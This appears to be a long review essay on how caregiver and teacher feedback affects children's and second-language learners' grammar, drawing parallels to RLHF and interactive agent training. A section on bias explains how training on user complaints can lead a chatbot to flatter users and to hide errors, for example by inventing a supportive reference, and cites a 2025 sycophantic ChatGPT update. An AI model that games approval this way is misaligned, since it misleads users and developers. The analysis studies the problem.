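A clarification request gives the child less information than a reformulation, because it doesn't contain the correct form. But the parent can make one without working out what the child meant. In an example from *Learning Grammar from Caregiver Feedback* (Fourtassi, 2026), a child says "Need some milk", the caregiver says "Hm?", and the child tries again with "I need some milk".

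Counting such exchanges in bulk requires a way to decide which of the children's utterances are grammatical. This is difficult because it depends on context: "milk" alone is a fine answer to "What do you want?". Nikolaus, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Annotation of Grammaticality in Child-Caregiver Conversations*, labelled more than 4,000 utterances by hand, judging each in its context, and trained a language model to label others automatically. Fourtassi puts the automatically labelled collection at 276,200 utterances from 321 children. At least 40% of the children's errors were omissions of something obligatory, like the "I" in the request for milk.

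In a large study of transcribed conversations, *Communicative Feedback in Response to Children's Grammatical Errors*, Nikolaus, Fourtassi and Laurent Prévot found that clarification requests are more likely after ungrammatical utterances, and acknowledgements such as "okay" are more likely after grammatical ones.

These are only differences in likelihood, since caregivers also say "what?" to good sentences. Marcus has objected that a child would have to repeat an error implausibly often to learn from such uncertain reactions that it was wrong. When a program labels the sentences, the measured difference may be smaller than the true one, because random labeling errors mix good and bad sentences.

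However, part of the gap may have little to do with grammar. *Communicative Feedback as a Mechanism Supporting the Production of Intelligible Speech* found evidence that clarification requests help children to speak intelligibly, and parents do say "what?" when a child mumbles. If children mumble more when they are struggling with a sentence, the parent may be reacting to the mumbling. Transcripts also leave out most of what a child can see and hear. Liu and colleagues note that caregivers also show whether they have understood through tone of voice, gaze, gesture and facial expression.

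Clarification questions are prominent in Demetras and colleagues' recordings partly because of how they sorted the replies. They counted "This is your house?", said with a rising tone, as a clarification question, so their category includes replies that others would call reformulations. They also counted mispronunciations as errors.

### Whether children use it

The recordings show what children do right after a parent reacts, and the results conflict. *Communicative Feedback in Response to Children's Grammatical Errors* found that children's grammar improved in the turn right after a clarification request. The sentence after a bad one is often better anyway, so this improvement is most informative when compared with what follows errors that nobody questioned.

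Morgan and colleagues describe a 1992 study in which Michael Farrar found that children of 23 months were two to three times more likely to imitate a piece of grammar when it came in a corrective reformulation than when it came in another kind of reply. But they were also three times more likely to repeat their original error. Both can happen if a reformulation keeps the child on the same sentence, which gives him another chance to correct the error or repeat it. This also fits what Waller and colleagues found with plurals, where children repeated the error more often than they took up the correction.

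To look for lasting change, Morgan and colleagues returned to the recordings of Adam, Eve and Sarah and tracked two kinds of error over months. The first was leaving out an article. The children did this with nearly half of the more than 9,000 nouns that needed one, often using the same noun with and without an article in a single turn. Adults reformulated this error so often that any benefit should have been easy to see.

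Morgan and colleagues saw no short-term benefit from reformulations. When Adam left out an article and an adult reformulated what he had said, he used an article with his next noun 23% of the time, compared with 34% when the adult moved on without reformulating. Eve's figures were 29% and 37%. Sarah showed no significant difference, and the difference for Adam and Eve disappeared when the researchers counted only reformulations that added an article and nothing else.

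The long-term analysis is the one people argued about. Both a child's grammar and the running total of reformulations it has heard go up with age, so they correlate, but so would the number of animal crackers it has eaten (the comparison is Morgan and colleagues' own). To get around this they borrowed a method that economists use to ask whether interest rates predict employment. They removed the steady upward trend from the data and fitted an equation of this form:

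g(t) = a₁·g(t−1) + a₂·g(t−2) + … + b₁·r(t−1) + b₂·r(t−2) + … + error

Here g(t) is the share of nouns that the child used with an article, right or wrong, in one two-week period, and r(t) is the number of reformulations per noun. The a terms predict g(t), the measure of the child's grammar, from its recent values. The b terms show whether recent reformulations improve the prediction, and whether more of them predict a higher or lower g(t). If reformulations correct errors, the b's should be positive.

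For all three children, the reformulations improved the prediction, and most of the b's were negative, meaning that more reformulations than usual went with worse grammar over the following weeks. Malformed questions gave much the same result for Adam and Sarah, but Eve had too few transcripts to analyse. Morgan and colleagues concluded that reformulations don't work as corrections. They suggested that children take them as encouragement to vary their speech, as if the parent meant "That was one way of saying it. Now here's another." On this view, a child learns the correct form from a reformulation but also takes it to mean that the wrong form is acceptable.

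Morgan and colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in their analysis. Eve's series had only 20 recording sessions. To avoid missing effects in such short series, they kept terms that met a very lenient standard of significance, and they relied on agreement between the children to guard against false positives.

Bohannon, Padgett and colleagues (1996) replied with a more basic objection in *Useful evidence on negative evidence*. They generated artificial records from four simulated kinds of learner and ran the same regressions on them. In one kind, reformulations were the only cause of learning. In the others, they added to learning from other sources, held it back, or had no effect. The regressions could not distinguish the four kinds, so they can't show that reformulations do harm.

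Reformulations can help a child yet appear harmful in the data, as a made-up case shows. Suppose Adam spends a month trying out longer sentences. His article use drops from 60% to 50%, and his mother, hearing more mistakes, reformulates 15 nouns in every hundred instead of 10. If each of the five extra reformulations raises his article use by half a point, it would have fallen to 47.5% without them. The record shows more reformulations and worse grammar than usual, even though every reformulation helped. The equation includes terms for past grammar to correct for such periods. But a couple of hours of recording gives only a rough measure of how a child was speaking that fortnight, and whatever it misses can be wrongly attributed to the reformulations. Hospital records pose the same problem, since doctors give the most medicine to the sickest patients.

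Bohannon and colleagues' reply removes the evidence that reformulations hold children back, but it gives no evidence that they help. It doesn't change the counts, and it accepts Morgan and colleagues' data on when parents reformulate as confirmation of earlier reports. So the recordings establish fairly well that parents' reactions contain information about children's errors, at least for two-year-olds in the mostly English-speaking families that researchers have recorded. The recordings also show that children sometimes use the corrected form right away, but they can't show that a reaction caused a child to drop an error for good.

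More recordings of the same kind would not show whether caregivers' feedback affects how children learn grammar. A 2023 corpus study by Riccardo Fusaroli and others, which Liu and colleagues mention, found that children whose caregivers reused their sentence structures later made more progress in grammar. That result is more encouraging than Morgan and colleagues' but open to the same doubt, because children who already speak well give caregivers more structures worth reusing. Children also get several kinds of feedback at once, and it would be unethical to withhold one for years to test its effect. This is why Liu and colleagues, like Nikolaus and Fourtassi in *Modeling Children's Grammar Learning via Caregiver Feedback in Natural Conversations*, turned to language models trained on caregivers' reactions.

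Morgan and colleagues also argue, without relying on the regressions, that even if corrections worked, they couldn't explain why children never make most of the logically possible errors. In Gold's model, an informant labels wrong sentences whether or not the learner has produced them, but a parent reacts only after the child makes a mistake. No parent, they remark, ever says "Now listen carefully, here's an example of a sentence that's not English". Gold's learner has unlimited time, so it could make every possible error and wait for the corrections. Children make only a tiny fraction of those errors, so they get no corrections for the rest. Morgan and colleagues credit inborn constraints for the errors children never make, though a general preference for simple rules or an expectation about what people normally say might partly explain them too.

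## How many ambiguous reactions it takes to identify an error

A parent's reaction gives a child only a little information about an error, because parents also say "what?" to grammatical sentences. In *Negative evidence in language acquisition*, Marcus (1993) asked how a child could use such noisy feedback, a question earlier researchers had skipped. He calculated that a child would have to repeat a sentence verbatim at least 85 times to decide with reasonable certainty that it was ungrammatical. Children don't do this, so Marcus concluded that they must unlearn their errors through internal mechanisms.

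### Marcus's other objections

Marcus also pointed out that no kind of noisy feedback reaches all children at all ages for all types of error. The recordings support this, since adults reworded some kinds of error far more often than others. Gordon (1990), in *Learnability and Feedback*, had already answered Bohannon and Stanowicz by explaining the claims of learnability theory. Reactions to some errors provide far less information than Gold's informant does.

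If children overcome an error that nobody reacts to, they don't need feedback to overcome it, but feedback could still help the children who get it. *What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?* (Dąbrowska, 2015) cites several studies in which children treated clarification requests and recasts as negative evidence and spoke more grammatically afterwards. Feedback may therefore be useful even if Marcus is right that it isn't necessary.

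His remaining objection is that researchers may create the pattern themselves by defining parents' replies relative to what the child said. Because nearly everything parents say is grammatical, any child's sentence that a parent repeats exactly was almost certainly grammatical, whether or not the parent was paying attention to grammar.

This objection affects some measures more than others. Liu and colleagues detect acknowledgements partly by how much of the child's utterance the caregiver repeats, as when "It isn't very nice, is it?" gets the answer "It isn't." They also measure how far a reply reuses the child's sequences of word classes, such as an article followed by a noun. A caregiver who speaks correctly will seldom reuse a sequence that occurs only in mistakes, so both measures can be higher for good sentences even if the caregiver never noticed a bad one. The objection mostly doesn't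 apply to clarification requests, because "What?" is the same word whatever the child said. A child can still learn from an exact repetition that an adult would say the sentence too, but that is positive evidence.

MacWhinney (2004), in *A multiple process solution to the logical problem of language acquisition*, based his reply on positive evidence. He accepted Marcus's point that parents' feedback doesn't consistently separate good sentences from bad ones. In his example, a child says "Nobody don't like me" and the mother answers "Nobody likes you? Sure they do." She never calls the sentence wrong, but her answer contains the correct form. The child still has to drop the incorrect one. MacWhinney also quoted a well-known exchange, recorded by David McNeill, in which a mother openly corrected the same sentence for eight rounds, after which the child said "Nobody don't likes me".

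### The odds in a single reaction

Newer counts make it possible to work through Marcus's question step by step. In the data behind *Modeling Children's Grammar Learning via Caregiver Feedback in Natural Conversations*, caregivers asked for clarification after 18.3% of ungrammatical utterances and 13.6% of grammatical ones. Suppose that a child has no idea whether a sentence is wrong, so the odds of an error are 1 to 1. Each reaction multiplies the odds by its probability after an error, divided by its probability after a correct sentence:

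request: 0.183 / 0.136 ≈ 1.35

no request: 0.817 / 0.864 ≈ 0.95

A single request for clarification, such as "what?", raises the probability of an error from 50% to about 57%, while a reply without one lowers it to about 49%. It therefore takes about 5.3 replies without a request to cancel the effect of one request. A wrong sentence draws only about 4.5 such replies for every request, so the odds of an error gradually rise, whereas a correct sentence draws about 6.4, so they gradually fall.

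To find out how fast they creep, it is easiest to take logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition. If the sentence is wrong, the average reaction adds

0.183 × ln(0.183/0.136) + 0.817 × ln(0.817/0.864) ≈ 0.0543 − 0.0457 = 0.0086

The child might want 95% certainty, which is odds of 19 to 1. The natural logarithm of 19 is 2.944, and 2.944 / 0.0086 is roughly 340, so the child needs about 340 reactions on average. Over that many, a wrong sentence draws about 62 requests and a correct one about 46, and chance alone could easily shift either number by six or seven.

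This is four times Marcus's figure, but the two can differ this much because the number of repetitions depends heavily on the rates. By the same method, a reaction that followed 20% of errors and 11% of correct sentences would take about 86 repetitions. Halving the gap between the two rates roughly quadruples the number. Errors in the automatic labelling may have narrowed the measured gap, so 340 may be too high. Caregivers' acknowledgements, the second signal in *Communicative Feedback in Response to Children's Grammatical Errors*, would also lower the number, and would halve it if they were independent of the requests and equally informative.

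Other assumptions make the child's task look easier than it is. One is that the child knows both rates in advance and keeps a perfect tally. Another is that the reactions are independent, although a mother who has just worked out what a sentence means is less likely to ask about it again. Starting at even odds is also generous. If only one sentence in ten of this kind is wrong, the odds start at 1 to 9 and the child needs about 600 reactions.

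### How much a comparison label is worth

An annotator who compares two chatbot answers gives a much stronger signal. Suppose she picks the better answer 75% of the time. Each choice then multiplies the odds that the chosen answer is better by 0.75 / 0.25, or 3, and the average label adds

0.75 × ln 3 − 0.25 × ln 3 ≈ 0.549

Dividing 2.944 by 0.549 gives about 5.4 labels, but the developer can only collect whole labels. A lead of two votes gives odds of only 9 to 1 and a lead of three gives 27 to 1, so the developer has to wait for a lead of three, which takes six labels on average. One such label provides about as much evidence as 64 of the caregivers' reactions, although labelers face an easier question because they only rank two answers.

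Whether 75% is realistic is harder to check, because developers usually report how often raters agree with each other, which is not the same as how often they are right. If two raters are each right with probability q and make their mistakes independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

For q = 0.75, two raters should agree 62.5% of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., Anthropic, 2022) reported a rate close to this, about 63%, between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers who supplied the comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., OpenAI, 2022) reported about 73% agreement among the people who labelled its training data and 77% among a separate group. By the same formula, those raters were right about 84%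 and 87% of the time, and three labels would be enough. For these datasets, 75% is therefore realistic or even cautious, provided that the raters' mistakes are independent. If they all tend to prefer the longer answer, they will agree more often than their accuracy alone would predict.

### Learning from similar sentences

No child will say the same sentence 340 times, and a chatbot seldom gives the same long answer twice. Both could avoid needing this repetition by pooling reactions to similar outputs.

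Spivey-Knowlton and Saffran (1995), in *Inducing a Grammar Without an Explicit Teacher*, simulated learners of miniature languages. Each language had six elements and therefore 36 possible pairs of neighbours, of which between 19 and 30 were ungrammatical. One learner began by assuming that every pair was allowed, and produced pairs at random. A wrong pair drew a correction 20% of the time, a correct pair never did, and one correction was enough to rule a pair out for good. Even though no correction was mistaken, the learner had to produce between 242 and 315 pairs on average, depending on the language, before it had ruled out all but one of the errors. The last few errors took the longest. In the language with 17 correct pairs, a learner with two errors left makes one of them in 2 of every 19 utterances and is corrected for a fifth of those, so it waits about 48 utterances for the next correction.

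Another learner in the same study only listened. After each element it predicted the next one, then strengthened the prediction that had come true and weakened the other five. It learned faster in all twelve languages, and the speaking learner would have needed corrections for 45–65% of its errors to keep up. Spivey-Knowlton and Saffran trace the advantage to how the learning spreads. A correction teaches the speaker about one pair, whereas every pair that the listener hears teaches it about all six elements that might have come next. (It works by indirect negative evidence, which is easy to use here because every permitted pair turns up regularly. Real grammars are far less obliging, as Spivey-Knowlton and Saffran acknowledge.)

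A reward model generalizes from people's reactions in a comparable way, since a complaint about one answer also lowers the scores of similar ones. In the recordings that Morgan and colleagues studied, three children, Adam, Eve and Sarah, left out some 4,000 articles. A learner that treated all of these as the same mistake would have more than ten times the 340 reactions it needed, without anybody repeating a sentence.

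The result now depends on which outputs the model treats as similar. If it groups "falled" with "goed" and "runned", a puzzled reaction to any of them counts against adding -ed to irregular verbs. If it groups "falled" with "called" and "stalled", which look more alike, a puzzled reaction to "falled" also counts against two correct words. Poor grouping also slows learning. Suppose 75% of the sentences in one group are wrong and 25% in another. At the caregivers' rates, the two groups would draw requests 17.1% and 14.8% of the time, which is half the original gap, and it would take about 1,400 reactions to tell which group is which.

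So pooling weakens Marcus's number more than his conclusion. A learner can do without verbatim repetition only if it already has a good idea of which sentences belong together, and it can't get this from the reactions at the start. Children must get it from inborn constraints or from all the speech they have heard. A reward model gets most of it from the language model it was built from, which was trained on a great deal of text before there was any feedback.

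### Why more reactions don't remove bias

Pooling many reactions reduces random noise. If users complain about 10% of answers of some kind, the complaint rate in a sample of 100 answers will typically be off by about three percentage points, and in a sample of 10,000 by about 0.3. But a larger sample only brings the measured rate closer to the true rate of complaints, which can be very different from the rate of errors.

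A model trained to predict whether a user will complain minimizes its loss by predicting the actual complaint rate for each kind of answer. The data doesn't record which complaints were deserved or which errors went unnoticed. Users can't object to mistakes they don't notice, and they object to some correct answers, such as being told that their plan won't work. They may be happier with an invented reference that supports the plan.

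Suppose, then, that visible errors draw complaints 30% of the time, correct answers 10% and concealed errors 5%. A reward model trained to avoid complaints ranks the concealed error first, the correct answer second and the visible error last. Its score for each is the logarithm of the odds that nobody complains, which is 2.94 for the concealed error, 2.20 for the correct answer and 0.85 for the visible error. The formula for the best policy under RLHF, which multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), then shows what training does to a chatbot that starts out right half the time:

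| Kind of answer | Complaints | Share before training | Share with β = 1 | Share with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible error | 30% | 30% | 8% | 1% |
| Correct | 10% | 50% | 50% | 35% |
| Concealed error | 5% | 20% | 42% | 63% |

With β = 1, complaints fall from 15% of answers to about 9%, but the chatbot is still wrong half the time because concealed errors have replaced visible ones. With β = 0.5, which lets the policy drift further from the starting model, complaints fall to 7% and the share of wrong answers rises to nearly 65%.

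A learner may have the reaction rates for visible errors and correct answers but no category for concealed errors. By the odds calculation, it needs about 25 reactions on average to reach 19-to-1 odds that a correct answer is correct. It needs only about 16 to reach the same odds that a concealed error is correct, because users object to concealed errors even less than to correct answers. A bias of this general kind appeared in 2025, when a ChatGPT update that OpenAI had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings turned out to flatter people.

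Caregivers' reactions have the same weakness. Parents also say "what?" when a child mumbles, and they may let a clearly spoken "I goed home" pass. Training on these reactions would therefore produce a preference for clear speech rather than for correct grammar, and adding more recordings would not change that.

Paid annotators reduce the problem only to the extent that they notice mistakes users miss. Their 75% accuracy could be an average of 80% on nine pairs in ten and 30% on the tenth, where the worse answer's mistake is hard to see. Six labels per pair would usually identify the better answer in the first nine. On the tenth, collecting more labels would make the majority more likely to be wrong. A developer could discover this only by checking some answers in a way that doesn't depend on how they look, such as running the code or looking up the reference.

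## What controlled experiments on human learners found

Parents choose when to correct their children, so recordings can't show whether the corrections caused any improvement. In an experiment, the researcher can give every learner the same correct words and vary only whether they come before a mistake or right after it. If learners do better when the correct word follows their own mistake, they have learned something from the pairing of the two that they didn't learn from the word alone.

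### Correcting invented verbs

Matthew Saxton ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 1997. He taught 36 children, about five years old on average, six invented verbs with irregular past tenses, such as "pell", which became "pold". According to Waller and colleagues, who later used a similar design, the children heard the correct past tense of some verbs and then repeated it. For other verbs, they first tried to produce the past tense themselves, perhaps guessing "pelled", and then heard the correct form.

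The children used the correct form more often, and persisted in fewer errors, when it had come as a correction. Waller and colleagues put the effect size, measured as Cohen's d, at 5.2. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. At a d of 0.5, the average learner in the better group does better than about 69% of the other group. At 5.2, the two sets of scores hardly overlap, and six children would be enough to detect the difference.

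Saxton explained the result with his contrast theory. A child who only hears "pold" learns that this form exists but has no reason to give up "pelled", since some English verbs have two accepted past tenses, such as "dreamed" and "dreamt". When an adult says "pold" immediately after the child has said "pelled" about the same event, the child can see that the adult chose a different form to express the same meaning. This contrast gives the child both a reason to reject "pelled" and a form to replace it. A puzzled "what?" doesn't supply another form, so in Saxton's account it can only prompt a child to recall a correct form that he has already learned.

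The 1997 experiment measured immediate effects, but Saxton and others repeated it in 1998 over five weeks and again found that corrections worked better. In *Negative Input for Grammatical Errors* (2005), Saxton, Backley and Gallaway looked for lasting effects outside the laboratory by recording twelve two-year-olds talking with adults, then again 12 weeks later. They tracked 13 kinds of grammatical error. For three of these, children who had received more corrections at first made more progress. Hearing the correct forms at other times had no such effect on any of the 13.

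Detectable effects on three of 13 kinds of error are probably more than luck, since we would expect fewer than one false positive at the usual 5% threshold. But corrections made no detectable difference for the other ten. The study was also observational, so the children who got more corrections may have differed in some other way.

### Correcting errors that children already make

The purpose of the activity in Saxton's experiment was to learn the words. Children usually learn language while doing something else, so Waller and colleagues hid the lesson in a game. Over Zoom, an experimenter told three- and four-year-olds that her dream machine was broken and asked them to help her remember her dreams. The children described pictures of things with irregular plurals, such as mice, geese and teeth, and things with regular plurals, such as snakes.

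The game tested two opposing ideas about mistakes. One is that a mistake helps because the learner can compare it with the correct word and adjust. The other is that a child who says "mouses" while looking at mice strengthens the link between that word and the animals, so it is better to prevent the mistake.

In the first experiment, 30 children heard the correct plural before their turn, as in "I remember a snake and some snowmen". Another 26 heard it after their turn, even when they had already used it themselves, so that both groups heard it equally often. A second experiment gave 99 children both treatments, with different words for each. The table shows how often children got irregular plurals wrong before and after the game.

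| Experiment | When the child heard the correct plural | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Before speaking | 68% | 48% |
| First | After speaking | 69% | 64% |
| Second | Before speaking | 81% | 55% |
| Second | After speaking | 85% | 61% |

In Waller and colleagues' first experiment, corrections had no effect distinguishable from chance. They suspected the design of the game was the reason. A child had to say something like "one snake and two snowmen", and the experimenter could identify her dream from the numbers, so the plural endings hardly mattered. In the second experiment, pictures moved into a cloud and the child only had to name them, so the nouns were the information she had to convey. The corrections then worked about as well as hearing the word first.

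The comparison between the two experiments is less reliable than the comparisons within each, because the second experiment was also larger and used a different design. Still, the size of the change suggests that children can hear a good correction and learn nothing from it if they are paying attention to another part of the sentence.

Corrections worked no better than hearing the right word in advance in either experiment, although Saxton had found that they worked better. Waller and colleagues point out that the children in Saxton's study had probably never said "pelled" before, whereas a four-year-old may have said "mouses" many times. An old error is harder to unlearn, and saying it again gives the child more practice at it. Young children also catch fewer of their own mistakes than adults do and have more trouble suppressing something they have just said.

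The two treatments also differed in what the children practised saying. Those who heard "snowmen" first then said it themselves, while those who heard it afterwards usually went straight on to the next picture, so they practised only their own version. Waller and colleagues deliberately didn't ask them to repeat the correct word, because children in recordings of family conversations rarely do, but they think asking would probably have made the corrections more effective.

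The second experiment may also understate the difference between the treatments. Each child learned some words under each treatment, and the words included "men", "women" and "snowmen". A child who heard "snowmen" in advance could easily have worked out "women" from it.

The game lasted about 15 minutes and the test came at the end, so corrections might have an advantage that takes longer to appear. Waller and colleagues note that in the 1998 study by Saxton and others, the benefit of corrections grew over time. Their own experiments show that children can reduce these errors without being corrected, as long as they hear the right word at a useful moment and say it.

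### Recovering without hearing the right word

In *Error and expectation in language learning*, Ramscar, Dye and McCauley (2013) also withheld the correct plurals. They argued that children constantly predict what they are about to hear, and that a failed prediction, such as expecting "mouses" and hearing "mice", is itself negative evidence.

To work out the consequences, they used the Rescorla–Wagner model, which psychologists developed to explain how animals learn. In its simplest form, each cue that is present changes by

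learning rate × (what happened − what all the present cues together predicted)

Suppose the sight of several things predicts an -s ending with a strength of 0.6, and the sight of something mouse-like adds 0.2, for a total of 0.8. The child then hears "mice", which has no -s ending, so the outcome is 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, each cue loses 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Next the child sees several rats and hears "rats", which restores some of the strength of "several things" but leaves "mouse-like" unchanged. After enough of these experiences, the child still expects -s for several things, except when they are mice.

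The model also makes the strange prediction that the effect of ordinary plurals reverses as a child learns. Early on, each ordinary plural, such as "rats" or "dolls", strengthens the child's general expectation of -s and so makes "mouses" more likely. Later, that expectation is about as strong as it can get, so more ordinary plurals add little to it. They still help the child learn what "mice" does not refer to, because a child who sees rats and half expects an irregular word will be wrong. At that stage, thinking about rats should make "mouses" less likely.

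Ramscar and colleagues tested this on 38 four-year-olds and 40 six-year-olds. The children first named pictures for a Cookie Monster puppet, including six irregular plurals, and the puppet encouraged them whatever they said. Half the children then did a memory task with pictures of things with regular plurals, such as rats and cows. They answered only yes or no, so they neither said nor heard any plurals. The other children did a similar task with colours. Finally, all the children named the original pictures again.

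The six-year-olds who had thought about rats and cows made fewer errors afterwards, down from 2.25 out of six to 1.5. The four-year-olds made more, up from 2.54 to 3.27. The colour task had little effect on errors in either group.

The evidence for improvement is weaker for the four-year-olds than for the six-year-olds. With a t value of 1.76 and about 15 children in the comparison, the two-sided p-value is about 0.10, but the paper reports p < 0.02. A second way of scoring the four-year-olds' answers gave a clearer result. The six-year-olds' improvement is more surprising, because an adult had just responded warmly to their mistakes through the puppet.

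Children of this age already know the word "mice", even if they don't always use it, so the experiment shows how a child can stop using a wrong form when the right one is in memory. It doesn't show that a child could learn "mice" by thinking about rats. The child has to hear the word, though not as a correction. Together with Waller and colleagues' results, the experiment makes it hard to argue that children need correction to stop saying "mouses".

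### Corrections that sound like agreement

Unlike small children, second-language students can say how they understood a correction. Their answers help explain why so many corrections fail.

Language teachers use reformulations, or recasts, more than any other kind of correction. In *Corrective Feedback and Learner Uptake* (1997), Roy Lyster and Leila Ranta analysed 18 hours of lessons in four classrooms in the Montreal area, where children studied ordinary school subjects in French. They counted how often each kind of feedback led students to repair the error in their next turn.

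| Teacher's response to an error | Share of all feedback | Followed by a repair |
|---|---|---|
| Recast | 55% | 18% |
| Elicitation, such as starting the sentence for the student to finish | 14% | 46% |
| Clarification request | 11% | 28% |
| Comment or question about the grammar | 8% | 45% |
| Explicit correction | 7% | 36% |
| Repeating the student's error | 5% | 31% |

Recasts had the lowest success rate, even though a student only has to repeat what the teacher has just said. They still produced the most repairs in total because the teachers used them so often. The table somewhat exaggerates their weakness, because an elicitation requires the student to answer, whereas a teacher often keeps talking after a recast and leaves no gap for a repair.

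In *How Do Learners Perceive Interactional Feedback?*, Alison Mackey, Susan Gass and Kim McDonough (2000) had ten learners of English and seven learners of Italian do a task in conversation with a fluent speaker, who corrected some of their errors in passing. Afterwards the learners watched a video of the conversation and described what they had been thinking. The learners of English recognised 83% of vocabulary corrections and 60% of pronunciation corrections for what they were, but only 13% of grammar corrections. One learner said "It have mixed colors", heard "It has mixed colors", and later commented that the other speaker had just repeated the sentence.

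That learner's mistake was reasonable, because people often repeat part of what someone has said to show that they have understood, and a recast of a small grammatical error sounds almost the same. Lyster showed in a 1998 study of the same French lessons that teachers also repeated correct sentences, for much the same conversational purposes as recasts. They added words of approval such as "yes" or "that's right" to both recasts and repetitions. A teacher who answers "he goed home" with "Yes, he went home!" is approving of the story, like the mothers in Brown and Hanlon's study, so a student thinking about the story hears only praise.

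Wrong words and bad pronunciation are easier to notice because they can disrupt the conversation. Correcting "kitchen" to "chicken" changes what the sentence is about, while correcting "have" to "has" doesn't change anything either speaker cares about at that moment. The children in the first dream-machine game had the same problem with plurals.

*Recasts and Second Language Development* (Jennifer Leeman, 2003) suggests that recasts may help mainly by making the correct form stand out, rather than by providing negative evidence. The experiment tested how 74 learners of Spanish matched adjectives to nouns. One group received recasts. A second group found out when they had made an error but didn't hear the correct form. A third received no corrections, but the researcher stressed the relevant word endings in her own speech. The fourth had an ordinary conversation. Only the learners who received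 recasts and those who heard the stressed endings did better than the fourth group. Finding out about their errors, without hearing the correct form, did little for the second group.

Corrections help second-language learners on average. Shaofeng Li's *The Effectiveness of Corrective Feedback in SLA* (2010) combined 33 studies and found an overall effect size of 0.64, meaning the average corrected learner did better than about 74% of uncorrected ones. The effects of implicit feedback lasted better than those of explicit feedback.

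Lyster and Kazuya Saito judged recasts less favourably in *Oral Feedback in Classroom SLA* (2010), which covered 15 classroom studies with 827 learners. Recasts had an effect size of 0.53, compared with 0.83 for prompts, which are responses such as elicitations that push students to correct themselves. The setting may explain part of the disagreement, since Li found that corrections had larger effects in laboratories than in classrooms. A learner working with one researcher on one point of grammar is more likely to notice a recast than a child in a class of 25 trying to follow a science lesson.

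### Inferring the scope of a prohibition

Besides learning which words to avoid, people learn rules of conduct, often from a few examples of someone breaking them. Each example shows that one act was wrong, and the learner has to infer what else the rule forbids.

Suppose a new museum guard hears that a colleague broke a rule by propping open a gallery door. The rule might only forbid people to open the door, or it might also require them to close it if they find it open. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues argued in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* that people can choose between such rules using the size principle, by which examples that all fit a narrow rule count against a broader one. If the broader rule were correct, some examples would probably involve someone failing to close a door.

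The blog post *Learning social rules* (2016) describes experiments from that year that gave people sample violations of a rule and then asked about new cases. When all the examples were actions that caused a particular outcome, people extended the rule to other actions with similar outcomes, but not to merely failing to prevent the outcome.

*Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (2017) recounts that one example was enough to produce this narrow reading. The size principle can't explain that by itself. If the broad rule covered acts and failures to act equally, one example of an act would favour the narrow rule by only 2 to 1, and it would take three examples to reach 8 to 1. People must therefore already expect rules to be about acts. They might be born with this expectation, but the paper proposes that they learn it because most of the rules they meet are about acts. In one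 of its three studies, participants first learned either three rules about acts or three rules about consequences. Together, the studies indicate that people can use violations of several rules to learn what to expect of rules in general.

Learners can use the same reasoning to infer that a rule applies only to certain people. If only pupils get into trouble for running in a corridor, an observer may conclude that visitors are allowed to run. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir found, in experiments and computer models, that ordinary statistical inference can explain how people acquire such parochial rules, so there is no need to assume a deep tribal instinct.

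Examples of violations also leave most possible acts unmentioned, so a learner needs a default assumption about the rest. Experiments in *Unspoken Rules*, by Nichols and Gaus, found that people choose this default according to the kind of rules they have seen. Those who learn prohibitions tend to assume that whatever nobody has forbidden is allowed, while those who learn permissions tend to assume that whatever nobody has permitted is forbidden. Someone who learns only from objections will therefore usually assume that an act is allowed if nobody has objected to it.

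These inferences go wrong when the examples are a biased sample. A person propping a door open is much easier to notice than one who walks past an open door, so the guard may hear only about the first kind of violation even if the rule covers both. Similarly, chatbot users are more likely to object to something the chatbot said than to something important it left out. The experiments also used simple, invented rules. Real prohibitions have exceptions for self-defence, emergencies and honest mistakes, and a learner would need many more examples, or an explanation, to learn those.

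### When a correction gets through

For an implicit correction to work as a contrast, the learner has to know that both versions mean the same thing. The children in Saxton's study knew that "pelled" and "pold" described the same event. The museum guard hears what his colleague did wrong but doesn't see what the colleague should have done instead, so he has no pair to compare. He has to rely on assumptions about how people choose their examples, which is why a single example can mislead him about the scope of the rule.

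The correct version also has to come while learners still have their own version in mind, and they have to be attending to the part that changed. The experiments suggest that attention is the condition that fails most often. Parents, teachers and researchers supplied the correct form promptly, but learners were often thinking about the dream, the science lesson or the story rather than the correction.

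A learner who notices a correction must still be able to use it. Mackey and Jenefer Philp (1998), in *Conversational Interaction and Second Language Development*, studied people learning to form questions in English. The more advanced learners made more progress with intensive recasts than with conversation alone, but recasts helped much less when learners weren't ready for the harder questions. The learners who improved had seldom repeated the recasts, so a low rate of immediate repair, like the one in the French lessons, doesn't prove that the corrections were useless. Clarification requests are even harder to use, because the learner has to supply the correct form. Similarly, a chatbot trained with RLHF has to give a good answer at least sometimes before training can strengthen it.

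People can also do without correction more easily in grammar than in many other tasks. A noun normally has one plural, so a child who becomes confident of "mice" from hearing good examples stops saying "mouses". Most requests to a chatbot have many acceptable answers, so it can learn very little from one good answer about whether a different one is bad, and negative evidence matters more.

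## How people reward, punish and correct the agents they train

Researchers can program an artificial agent to interpret the same human reaction in several ways and see which one works, which they can't do with a child. For more than two decades they have had people train simulated dogs and small robots in real time, usually with buttons for reward and punishment. Much of this work is older than RLHF for chatbots, but it is still useful because it examined what people mean when they reward an agent, punish it or don't react at all.

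### Learning to predict approval

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, an early method related to today's reward models. The agent learns a function H(s, a) that predicts the reward the trainer will give for action a in situation s, then takes the action with the highest predicted reward. It ignores later rewards, on the theory that the trainer has already considered an action's consequences when rewarding it.

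People take about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react, and in that time a robot that makes a decision every 33 milliseconds makes 6 to 24 more. TAMER therefore divides each reaction among the recent actions. It assigns credit by timing alone, without the clues found in the wording of a complaint to a chatbot.

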